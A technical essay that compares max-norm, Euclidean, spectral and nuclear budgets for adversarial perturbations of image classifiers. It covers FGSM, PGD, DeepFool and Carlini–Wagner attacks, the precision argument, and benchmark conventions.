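The spectral solution is the identity matrix, the sum of the two patterns with equal weights. It leaves two pixels unchanged, although brightening them would raise the loss. Brightening them by the same amount as the others would push the even pattern past its limit, since the resulting all-ones matrix has spectral norm 2.

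If these were gradients of the correct label's lead, with the signs reversed, and the lead were 0.6, the attacker would need a budget of 0.10 in the max-norm, 0.19 in the Frobenius norm, 0.15 in the spectral norm or 0.20 in the nuclear norm.

### Equal ε is not equal allowance

The order of the gains, 6, 4, 3.16 and 3, follows from how the allowed sets are nested. At equal ε, the max-norm's set contains all the others, and enlarging a set cannot lower the maximum. The max-norm and nuclear solutions are the same pattern at different strengths, so the twofold difference in their gains comes entirely from that difference in strength.

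Scaling all four perturbations to a Frobenius norm of ε changes the gains to 3 for the max-norm solution, 3.16 for the Frobenius, 2.83 for the spectral and 3 for the nuclear. Scaling them to the same largest pixel change gives 6, 5, 4 and 6, in the same order. Each norm's own solution has the largest gain, or ties for it, when the perturbations are scaled by that norm.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest converting a max-norm budget of ε on an image with d pixel values to an Lp budget of ε·d^(1/p), or ε√d for the Euclidean norm. They trained one set of small networks on CIFAR-10 with max-norm attacks and another with Euclidean attacks. At equivalent budgets, the two sets had nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Across the networks, the sum of the absolute gradient entries was almost exactly proportional to the gradient's Euclidean norm, as expected if the entries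 behaved like independent draws from one distribution.

A purely random 32 by 32 gradient, with independent, normally distributed entries, is a useful reference case for the matrix norms too. At any fixed Euclidean length, the Frobenius solution has the highest gain. The sign perturbation achieves about 80% of that gain (the factor is √(2/π)), the spectral solution about 85%, and the rank-one solution about 35%. Real gradients have structure, and the more one pattern dominates the gradient, the closer the rank-one solution comes to 100%. The spectral solution falls towards 18% because it gives equal weight to patterns that hardly affect the loss.

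### How small changes add up

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues used the max-norm solution to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. Take a linear classifier whose score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and let m be the average absolute weight. Moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

ε × (sum of absolute weights) = εmn.

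The max-norm of this perturbation is ε for any n, but the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Many pixel changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score, so a classifier can be vulnerable without any unusual non-linearity.

Under a fixed Euclidean budget, the gain is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which grows only like √n if the weights keep their typical size. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many pixel values as a 32 by 32 one. The gain is therefore 49 times larger under a fixed max-norm budget but only 7 times larger under a fixed Euclidean one, because the attacker has to spread the same length over more pixels. If the Euclidean budget also grows like √n, the gain is again 49 times larger.

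Random noise of the same size changes the score far less than the sign perturbation does. If each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image moves up or down by ε at random, the average change in the score is zero. For normally distributed weights, the sign perturbation changes the score by about 44 times the standard deviation of that random change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on such examples to 17.9%.

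For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the most damaging max-norm perturbation exactly for any ε, because the loss depends on the image only through the linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The proportionality to n assumes that weights stay the same size as images grow, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that they don't. Standard practice gives a unit with n inputs starting weights of typical size 1/√n, so that its output does not grow with n. The gain then grows like √n under a max-norm budget but stays constant under a fixed Euclidean budget. They prove the same scaling for a broad class of untrained deep networks. To test it after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels and trained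 a separate network at each size. The sum of absolute gradients still grew like √n, though strong adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually removed it. Growth like √n is therefore better supported for deep networks than growth like n, and it still makes larger images easier to attack at a fixed max-norm budget.

### The same calculation in network training

Training a network reverses the problem by changing the weights to lower the loss. Bernstein and Newhouse show that several optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, solve the linearised problem under different norms. Without its running averages, Adam moves every weight by the sign of its gradient, as FGSM moves pixels. Shampoo, another optimiser, similarly reduces to a step along −UVᵀ.

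*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser of the same name whose main idea is the second kind of step. The optimiser averages recent gradients of a weight matrix and replaces the result with an approximation of UVᵀ, called the orthogonalised update. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists the large language models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the optimiser's uses, and the software library PyTorch includes it.

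A full singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon uses a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. In its simplest form, each round replaces a matrix A by 1.5A − 0.5AAᵀA. This keeps the singular vectors and changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves values between 0 and 1 towards 1. The example gradient, divided by its Frobenius norm, has singular values 0.949 and 0.316. Over five rounds the smaller one rises to 0.458, 0.640, 0.829, 0.958 and 0.997, by which point the matrix is almost the identity.

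The spectral norm suits weights because the spectral norm of a weight update limits how far a layer's output can move. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) uses this in a training method that works much like an attack on the weights. The method first pushes each weight matrix along UVᵀ to raise the loss, then computes the update from there. On two image classifiers, combining it with Muon gave the best validation accuracy of the methods compared. But a classifier does not use an image channel as a matrix that multiplies vectors, so a spectral budget for images needs a different justification.

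A search found no image attacks from 2025 or 2026 that use the orthogonalised step. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Muon updates the weights, while the image attacks keep their usual Lp budgets. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) applies an idea from weight optimisers to images, but its attack rescales the gradient pixel by pixel instead of orthogonalising it.

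### Curved losses and limited pixel values

The linear formula leaves out changes in the gradient along the step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the standard bound that accounts for them: if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, a step of length α raises the loss by at most α‖G‖ + Lα²/2. The true gain can also fall short of the linear estimate by up to Lα²/2, so doubling the step quadruples the possible error while only doubling the estimate.

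How much this matters at realistic budgets is an empirical question. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms closely predicted vulnerability, even to PGD, but they used a max-norm budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common 8/255. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir offer evidence at larger scales in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. They choose which wrong label to aim for by assuming that the classifier is almost linear over medium distances. On CIFAR-100 and the larger ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, did. It also succeeded on others and ran five times faster.

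The linear approximation gives a good direction for the perturbation, but a single step does less damage than is possible. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that later work showed FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a network is, and that PGD addresses this by computing a new gradient after each step. The solution for each norm can serve as the step direction. *Frame the adversary* (2026) derives its steps this way for an ellipsoidal budget.

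Limits on pixel values affect the four solutions differently. Under a max-norm budget, each pixel value has its own range of allowed changes, so the attacker can add ε·sign(G) to the image and clip it to valid values, and the resulting perturbation is still the best for the linearised loss. Under a Frobenius budget, clipping leaves part of the budget unused, which the attacker could have used to change other pixels more.

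Clipping a perturbation only after the search can make an attack much less successful. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested another budget, the sum of absolute changes, with an added cap on the change to any single value. Enforcing the cap and the pixel range throughout the search made attacks succeed on up to 88 percentage points more images than clipping finished perturbations to the cap. With caps of at most 32/255, attacks on ordinary networks kept a median 97% of their original success. The linear solution for this budget puts the whole change on the few pixel values with the largest gradients, but attacks that spread it more widely did almost as well.

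Clipping can push a perturbation over a spectral or nuclear budget. For example, the uniform shift with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has a nuclear norm of 2. If the last pixel is already at full brightness, clipping turns the rows into (1, 1) and (1, 0), which raises the nuclear norm to 2.24 and the rank from one to two. If the shift instead has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the last pixel is already black, clipping gives the same matrix and raises the spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62. Kazemi and colleagues clip only after the last step of their nuclear-norm attack, so the finished perturbation can exceed its stated budget. Shrinking the whole clipped perturbation, by about 11% in the nuclear example, brings it back within budget and keeps every pixel value valid, but loses some of the gain.

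## The case for limiting the largest pixel change

The original argument for the max-norm starts from the limited precision of cameras and image files. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an image with 8 bits per pixel value discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes that small, so when the classes are well separated, they expect it to keep its label under any perturbation whose max-norm is small enough for the sensor or file format to discard.

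An 8-bit file stores each pixel value separately and discards changes smaller than one brightness step (1/255). A max-norm budget also limits each change separately, whereas spectral and Frobenius budgets limit the changes jointly and so do not match this condition. On a CIFAR-10 image, changes of just under one step everywhere have a Frobenius norm of up to 55.4/255. A Frobenius budget that allows all of them also lets the attacker change a single pixel value by 55 steps, which any 8-bit file records. To exclude every one-step change, the Frobenius budget would have to be below 1/255, which would also exclude most of the changes that the file discards.

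### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers with FGSM, whose sign step increases the loss as much as a max-norm limit allows when the loss is linear. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, mislabelled a photograph of a panda after each input value changed by 0.007. This is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be 0.0039, so the network's inputs must have covered a range nearly two units wide.

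Their tests on whole datasets allowed larger changes to each pixel. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits. A softmax classifier turns weighted sums of the pixel values directly into probabilities, and a maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Confidence here means the probability the classifier assigns to its wrong answers.

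| Images and classifier | Budget | In brightness steps | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax classifier | 0.25 | 64 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 64 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1, after preprocessing | no direct equivalent | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so it amounts to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Multiplying it by 255 therefore does not convert it to brightness steps, and it is not comparable with the budget of 8/255 that later papers apply to unprocessed pixels.

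### How far precision takes the argument

Of these budgets, only the panda's is close to the storage precision, and it is slightly too large for the argument to hold. If the original is an 8-bit file, the attacker can save the altered image by rounding each value to the nearest step. Rounding removes changes of less than half a step, but it turns changes between half a step and a full step into a full step. A full-step change at every pixel therefore survives storage, though one can still call it trivial.

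Ordinary networks do fail at about this scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM against Inception v3, another ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images. The smallest budget they tried, two brightness steps, roughly halved its accuracy. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked the same network on 1,000 photographs it had labelled correctly. They changed the label on every one, with an average max-norm of 0.004, or one step. They also state that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any label the attacker wants, but their own averages for chosen labels are above one step, at 0.006 (about 1.5 steps) for a random label and 0.01 (about 2.6 steps) for the least likely one.

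Rounding can undo an attack that uses perturbations this small. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, note that rounding to 8 bits sometimes defeats the early L-BFGS attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean perturbation. Carlini and Wagner searched over continuous values and then rounded the result. Where rounding had weakened the attack, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this repair never failed. The precision argument therefore identifies a real fault in ordinary networks, one that occurs in images stored at 8 bits.

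The usual budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is eight times the storage step. The argument that one step should not change the label can't simply be repeated eight times to justify this budget. Its condition about well-separated classes covers only images that clearly belong to a class, and an image several steps away may not. Without that condition, repeating the argument would imply that a cat and a dog have the same label, since 255 steps can turn any 8-bit image into any other. A budget of eight steps therefore needs separate evidence that every image within it still shows the same thing.

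### Ink or no ink

Goodfellow and colleagues give such evidence for MNIST in a footnote. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the images are close to binary, since each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink". They conclude that a classifier should cope with perturbations in a range of width 0.5, from −0.25 to +0.25, and add that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

The precision argument applies here too, with one bit per pixel instead of eight. After a change of at most 0.25, an ink pixel is still at 0.75 or above and a blank one at 0.25 or below, so a threshold at 0.5 recovers the original. The same threshold works for any budget below 0.5, except at the few grey pixels along the edges of strokes. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which fools any classifier.

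The defence in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduces the number of bits per pixel value, or smooths the image, and compares the classifier's output before and after. It flags the image as a likely attack if the outputs differ greatly. Combinations of these steps detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms, when the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

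Coarse rounding alone removes small changes less reliably from photographs. With 4 bits, the permitted levels are 17 brightness steps apart, so rounding undoes a change of eight steps to a pixel that starts exactly on a level. But most pixels in a photograph start between levels. If their values are evenly spread, brightening them by eight steps makes 8 out of 17, or 47%, round to the next level up, which enlarges their change to 17 steps. The ink argument depends on pixels that are already near black or white, so it does not justify 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

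### Keeping the true label

Defenders of the max-norm for photographs appeal to what a viewer sees. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio limited most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 brightness steps per pixel because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Croce and colleagues took their leaderboard's limits from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that every image within the limit should keep its true label.

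One argument for the max-norm is that it preserves large differences between pixels. If two pixel values differ by D, they still differ by at least D − 2ε after the attack, because each can move by at most ε towards the other. With a budget of eight steps, an edge where the brightness jumps by 100 steps keeps a jump of at least 84. The attacker can erase or reverse only differences of 16 steps or fewer, such as faint texture. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 leaves at least 0.4 of the full contrast between ink and paper. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can remove all the contrast, producing the uniform grey image again.

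The leaderboard's Euclidean budget of 0.5 gives individual edges much less protection. An attacker can erase a difference of D between two neighbouring values by moving each one D/2 towards the other. This change has a Euclidean length of D/√2, so the budget lets the attacker erase any single difference of up to 0.71, or 180 brightness steps. Kumar gives an example in which changing one pixel in a small image of the digit 6 produces a 5, although the two images differ by less than 1% in Euclidean terms. If the pixel goes from full ink to blank, the change has the largest possible max-norm.

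Contrast is only part of what people see, and Carlini and Wagner warn that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. A limit of 8/255 preserves edges, which is a good reason to think it rarely changes what a photograph shows, but this doesn't explain why the limit should be 8/255 rather than 6/255 or 10/255.

### Practical advantages

A max-norm budget is easy to interpret and check. At 8/255, no stored value changes by more than eight steps, whatever the image's size, and anyone can confirm this by subtracting one file from the other. Interpreting a Euclidean budget per pixel requires knowing the image size. Spread evenly, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 steps, but each value of a 224 by 224 colour image by only a third of a step, which rounding to 8 bits would remove.

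Larger images are still easier to attack at the same ε, and researchers use different budgets for different datasets. The leaderboard uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 4/255 for ImageNet.

Enforcing the budget takes one line of code. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio give the rule for a pixel with original value X and proposed value X′, on the scale from 0 to 255:

new value = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

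If a pixel's original value is X = 250, the budget is ε = 8 and the proposed value is 262, the rule sets the pixel to 255. It enforces the budget and the valid pixel range at the same time, which no pixel-by-pixel rule can do for a Euclidean budget.

Step sizes are simple too, which is why Mądry and colleagues used sign steps. Their training attack on CIFAR-10 took seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of eight levels. Four steps in the same direction move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the budget, however small its gradient.

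The max-norm is less convenient when the attacker wants the smallest perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent gave very poor results when the quantity to minimise included the max-norm, because the norm depends only on the largest change. If one value has moved by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the norm penalises only the first, and the search can alternate between reducing one and reducing the other. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes were below it.

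A shared budget also lets researchers rank defences by robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard at the same budget, for a network that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. The newer figure comes from AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD alone, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference between the two figures.

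Comparing classifiers at a single budget ε can mislead. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a ranking at one ε may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one, and recommends plotting robustness over a range of budgets. The problem affects a fixed budget in any norm, and such plots work for the max-norm as well as for the others.

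### How the convention settled

Euclidean distance (L2) was in use before the max-norm. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack minimised it in 2013 to find adversarial examples for neural networks. Three years later, Carlini and Wagner listed three widely used distances: L2, the max-norm (L∞) and L0, the number of pixels changed. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double its L0 value.

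They designed an attack for each distance and used all three against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the output probabilities of another network. Each attack succeeded on every image they tried. They "pass no judgement" on which distance is optimal and call the search for a good measure an important open question. Their closing advice even favours the Euclidean (L2) distance. They tell defenders to establish robustness in L2, arguing that a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop the other two. This reasoning is clearest for L0, because their L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels, whereas their max-norm attack doesn't depend on the L2 attack.

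Software kept several measures in use. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes reference code for eleven attacks. FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, limit the max-norm of the perturbation. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the library's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack minimise Euclidean distance, and another attack changes a few pixels by large amounts. The report's example of how to publish a result gives the accuracy under "fgsm with eps of 0.3". The example omits the norm and the pixel scale, so a reader has to know that FGSM uses the max-norm and that 0.3 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1.

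Mądry and colleagues did much to set the standard budgets in 2017. They described the max-norm set as a "natural notion" for adversarial perturbations, citing the 2014 paper, and left fuller measures of visual similarity to future research. They trained and tested with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and eight brightness steps on CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. They published both networks and invited others to break them. Croce and colleagues report that testing new max-norm attacks on these networks became common practice.

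The rules of such a challenge influence which attacks people develop. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, object that the MNIST challenge's cap of 0.3 per pixel discouraged attacks designed for other norms. They dropped the cap and produced perturbations with a high max-norm but, in their assessment, minimal visible distortion.

Google Brain's competition at NIPS 2017 used the max-norm on a larger scale, with 156 attack programs and 107 defences in the final round. Kurakin and his co-organisers divided the images into batches of 100 and drew a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps for each batch. They gave the limit to every attack program and then projected each returned image into the allowed set, so no entry could gain by exceeding it. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on attacks that transfer between networks, describes the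 same range as a way to keep the changes imperceptible.

The next year's main contest, the Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018 (formerly NIPS), instead scored defences by the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which presents the winning method, reports these sizes as average Euclidean distances. The method beat the runner-up by 11.41%, among about 2,000 submissions.

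Croce and colleagues included the max-norm and the Euclidean distance in the leaderboard they opened in 2020, as the most studied settings. They describe robustness to small perturbations in such norms as necessary but not sufficient.

### Do most papers use the max-norm?

Kumar wrote in 2018 that most papers on adversarial perturbations define a perturbation's strength by the largest allowed change, and cited three papers for this. Only the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues clearly fits. Carlini and Wagner's paper used three distances. The third paper introduced defensive distillation and, according to Carlini and Wagner, argued for the defence's security mainly in terms of L0.

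The attacks that Xu and colleagues tested provide a rough check for the same period. If the three Carlini–Wagner attacks count separately, three of the seven attacks use the max-norm, two use the Euclidean distance and two use L0, so the max-norm was the most common choice but not the majority.

For defences, later evidence supports Kumar's claim. Bunzel counts the defended networks in each part of the leaderboard:

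| Images | Norm and budget | Defended networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max-norm, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Max-norm, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | Max-norm, 4/255 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 |

The max-norm accounts for 166 of the 186 leaderboard entries, or 89%. Part of this lead comes from the leaderboard having three max-norm categories and only one Euclidean one, by Bunzel's count. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset with both, and there the max-norm still leads by almost five to one. The count covers defences that researchers submitted for testing, so it is weaker evidence about papers that mainly present a new attack.

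The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, but the budgets are still in use. Bunzel's benchmark, published in July 2026, adopts all four unchanged. The 2026 attacks of Shirian and colleagues also limit how much any single value can change, which is a max-norm budget. This evidence concerns image classifiers, so it does not show which budgets are usual in attacks on models that take both images and text.

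## The case for Euclidean distance

The Euclidean length of a perturbation, which is the Frobenius norm of its matrix, depends on every changed pixel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used it when they coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image X they chose a wrong label and looked for the shortest perturbation E that makes the classifier output that label while X + E stays a valid image. The exact problem is hard for a neural network, so they minimised

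c × (length of E) + (loss of X + E for the chosen label)

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and tried different values of c. A larger c puts more weight on length, so the shortest perturbation comes from the largest c that still changes the label.

Szegedy and colleagues' analysis of why networks are unstable relies on the Euclidean norm, though they do not argue for it. The spectral norm of a layer's weights limits how much the Euclidean length of a change can grow in that layer, and the product of these limits bounds the growth through the whole network. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the limits of the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a bound this large does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out.

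They reported their results as the root-mean-square change, which is the Euclidean length divided by √n for n pixel values. This change averaged between 0.058 and 0.14 for six classifiers of handwritten digits, and 0.0065, or 1.7 brightness steps, for AlexNet. By contrast, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the attack and reported averages of 0.089 on digits and 0.0107 on ImageNet.

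Readers can easily confuse a perturbation's Euclidean length with its root-mean-square change. One formula in the 2013 paper rescales perturbations of digits to a Euclidean length of 0.1, but the accompanying results are for a root-mean-square change of 0.1, which is a Euclidean length of 2.8.

### The corner-pixel objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the max-norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice. They object that changing only the top left pixel by ε has the same max-norm as changing every pixel by ε. To a human observer, the two changes are not equally large, because the number of changed pixels matters as well as the largest change. Measured by Euclidean distance, changing every pixel of a 200 by 200 greyscale image by ε is 200 times as large a change as changing one pixel by ε.

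This objection is stronger against the max-norm as a description of one perturbation than as a budget. A max-norm budget lets an attacker change every pixel by the full amount, so whoever sets it must already make sure that such a change to the whole image is acceptable. A change to the corner pixel alone is then acceptable too. Tanay and Griffin themselves think the choice of norm matters little in practice, except that it determines the direction of the attack. They use Euclidean length so that they can move along the gradient instead of its signs.

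### Comparing sets of equal volume

A budget is valid if no perturbation within it changes an image's true label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, apply this test to both norms in an appendix responding to a lecture Ian Goodfellow gave that year. The lecture's example, which also appears in the slides of Goodfellow (2016), *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, shows three perturbations of digits, each with a Euclidean length of 3.96. One changes the true class, a random one does not, and one turns the digit into something that belongs to no class. The slides describe 3.96 as small and 7 as more typical. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25 has a length of 7 on a 28 by 28 image, so a Euclidean budget that allows the usual attack on digits also allows a real change of class.

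In the 2015 lecture, Goodfellow compared the Euclidean budget of 3.96 with a max-norm budget of 3.96/28 = 0.141 and argued that the max-norm budget prevents the change of class. Fawzi and colleagues consider this comparison unfair. The max-norm set lies entirely inside the Euclidean one and, with 784 pixels, fills less than 10⁻²⁴⁰ of the Euclidean set's volume. A set that much smaller will usually contain fewer problematic images, whatever its shape.

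They propose comparing sets of equal volume instead. A max-norm budget of η allows a cube of volume (2η)ⁿ. For large n, a ball of radius R has a volume of roughly (2πe/n)^(n/2) × Rⁿ, and equating the two gives

R = √(2/(πe)) × η√n ≈ 0.48 × η√n.

The max-norm budget that matches a length of 3.96 is therefore about 0.29, twice the lecture's budget. Fawzi and colleagues expect that even this budget may prevent changes of class, because digit images are almost black and white. They conclude that the max-norm is probably the better choice for digits.

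They give a counterexample for images with less contrast. A classifier has to tell a basketball from a football in pictures that contain black, white and a light grey of about 0.9. No pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two of the pictures, so a max-norm budget of 0.11 lets the attacker turn one ball into the other. The Euclidean budget of equal volume allows a root-mean-square change of only 0.053, which is too small to do this.

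The counterexample depends on the numbers chosen. A max-norm budget of 0.11 is 28 brightness steps, and the common budget of eight steps would also keep the two balls apart. The Euclidean budget works only because the balls differ over a large area. If the differing pixels change by 0.1, they must cover more than 28% of the picture to exceed a root-mean-square change of 0.053. Equal volume is also an imperfect way to make the comparison fair, because nearly all the images in either set are the original with noise added. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the right norm depends on the application, and they do not claim that Euclidean length is better in general.

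### Distance to a decision boundary

The geometric case for Euclidean length begins with a linear classifier of two classes. Its score for a flattened image x is f(x) = w · x + b, where w holds the weights, and its label is the sign of the score. The boundary between the labels is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The shortest way there is perpendicular to the surface, which is the direction of w, so the smallest perturbation and its length are

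E = −f(x)/‖w‖² × w  and  |f(x)|/‖w‖.

For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.7), the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 is 0.6. The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary, where the score is zero, is 0.6/5 = 0.12. The smallest perturbation that reaches it is (−0.072, −0.096).

With the dual norm of w in place of ‖w‖, the same formula gives distances in other norms, such as 0.6/(3 + 4) = 0.086 for the max-norm. The particular advantage of Euclidean length is its connection with angles. Suppose a linear classifier makes no errors and its boundary passes halfway between the mean images of the two classes, which are a distance D apart. The average distance from an image to the boundary is then

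(D/2) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the line joining the means. This holds because the score is linear, so the average distance over a class equals the distance of its mean image.

The average distance is largest when w points along the line between the means, and half as large when w is at 60 degrees to that line. Tanay and Griffin use this angle to explain adversarial examples. They argue that a boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images vary little, which brings it close to every image without causing errors on ordinary ones. According to their follow-up, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, the angle depends on how strongly training penalises large weights.

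Fawzi and colleagues prove the matching limit: when the classes are balanced and b is zero, a linear classifier that makes no errors has an average distance of at most D/2. For images of the digits four and five, each scaled to length 1, D/2 was only 0.14. The linear classifier they trained had an average distance of 0.08 and mislabelled 7% of the test digits.

### DeepFool

A neural network's boundary is curved, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the linear formula repeatedly. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. With more than two classes, each step computes the distance to every other label's boundary and moves toward the nearest one.

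Suppose the score of a two-pixel image is x₁² + x₂² − 0.25, so that the boundary is part of a circle of radius 0.5 around the all-black image. The image (0.6, 0.8) is at distance 1 from black, so its true distance to the boundary is 0.5. Its score is 0.75 and the gradient there has length 2, so DeepFool's first step has length 0.75/2 = 0.375. The next two steps have lengths 0.1125 and 0.0123, which brings the total to 0.4998, just short of the boundary. DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

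DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps on real networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took over 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. The table gives the size of DeepFool and FGSM perturbations in both norms, as a fraction of the image's size in the same norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a version of DeepFool that minimises the max-norm for the max-norm columns.

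| Network | DeepFool, Euclidean | FGSM, Euclidean | DeepFool, max-norm | FGSM, max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

FGSM's perturbations are 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in Euclidean length but only 2 to 3 times as large in the max-norm, the norm for which FGSM is designed. Part of the remaining gap arises because FGSM used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool fitted the size to each image. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so its lengths are upper bounds on the true distances.

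Researchers continued to develop Euclidean attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) presents one that needs as few as 100 steps, which makes it fast enough for adversarial training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with it withstood Euclidean attacks better than networks trained with the max-norm defence of Mądry and colleagues.

### Rotations of pixel space

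A rotation of pixel space replaces the pixel values with new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones, in such a way that all lengths and angles stay the same. It is not the same as turning the picture. In symbols, a rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ equal to the identity, and for a flattened perturbation e,

‖Qe‖² = eᵀQᵀQe = eᵀe = ‖e‖².

A Euclidean budget allows the same perturbations whether an attacker works with pixels or with frequencies, but a max-norm budget does not. For a 2 by 2 image, the frequency patterns are an even brightening, two kinds of stripe and a checkerboard, each with entries of ½ or −½. The perturbation with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has frequency coordinates 4, 0, 0 and 2. Its Euclidean length is √20 in both systems, but its largest coordinate is 3 in pixels and 4 in frequencies.

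Up to a constant factor, Euclidean length is the only norm that every rotation leaves unchanged, because any perturbation can be rotated into any other of the same length. This symmetry often makes proofs easier. Fawzi and colleagues show that for a linear classifier on n pixel values, random noise must be about √n times as long as the adversarial perturbation to change the label. They rotate the space so that the classifier's weight vector lies along the first axis. Only the first coordinate of the noise then affects the score, and in a random direction that coordinate is typically about 1/√n of the length. Their linear classifier for fours and fives tolerated random noise of length 0.97, twelve times its adversarial distance. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the image, relies on the same symmetry.

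But pixels are not arbitrary coordinates, because cameras and files round each value separately.

### Visible dots and larger images

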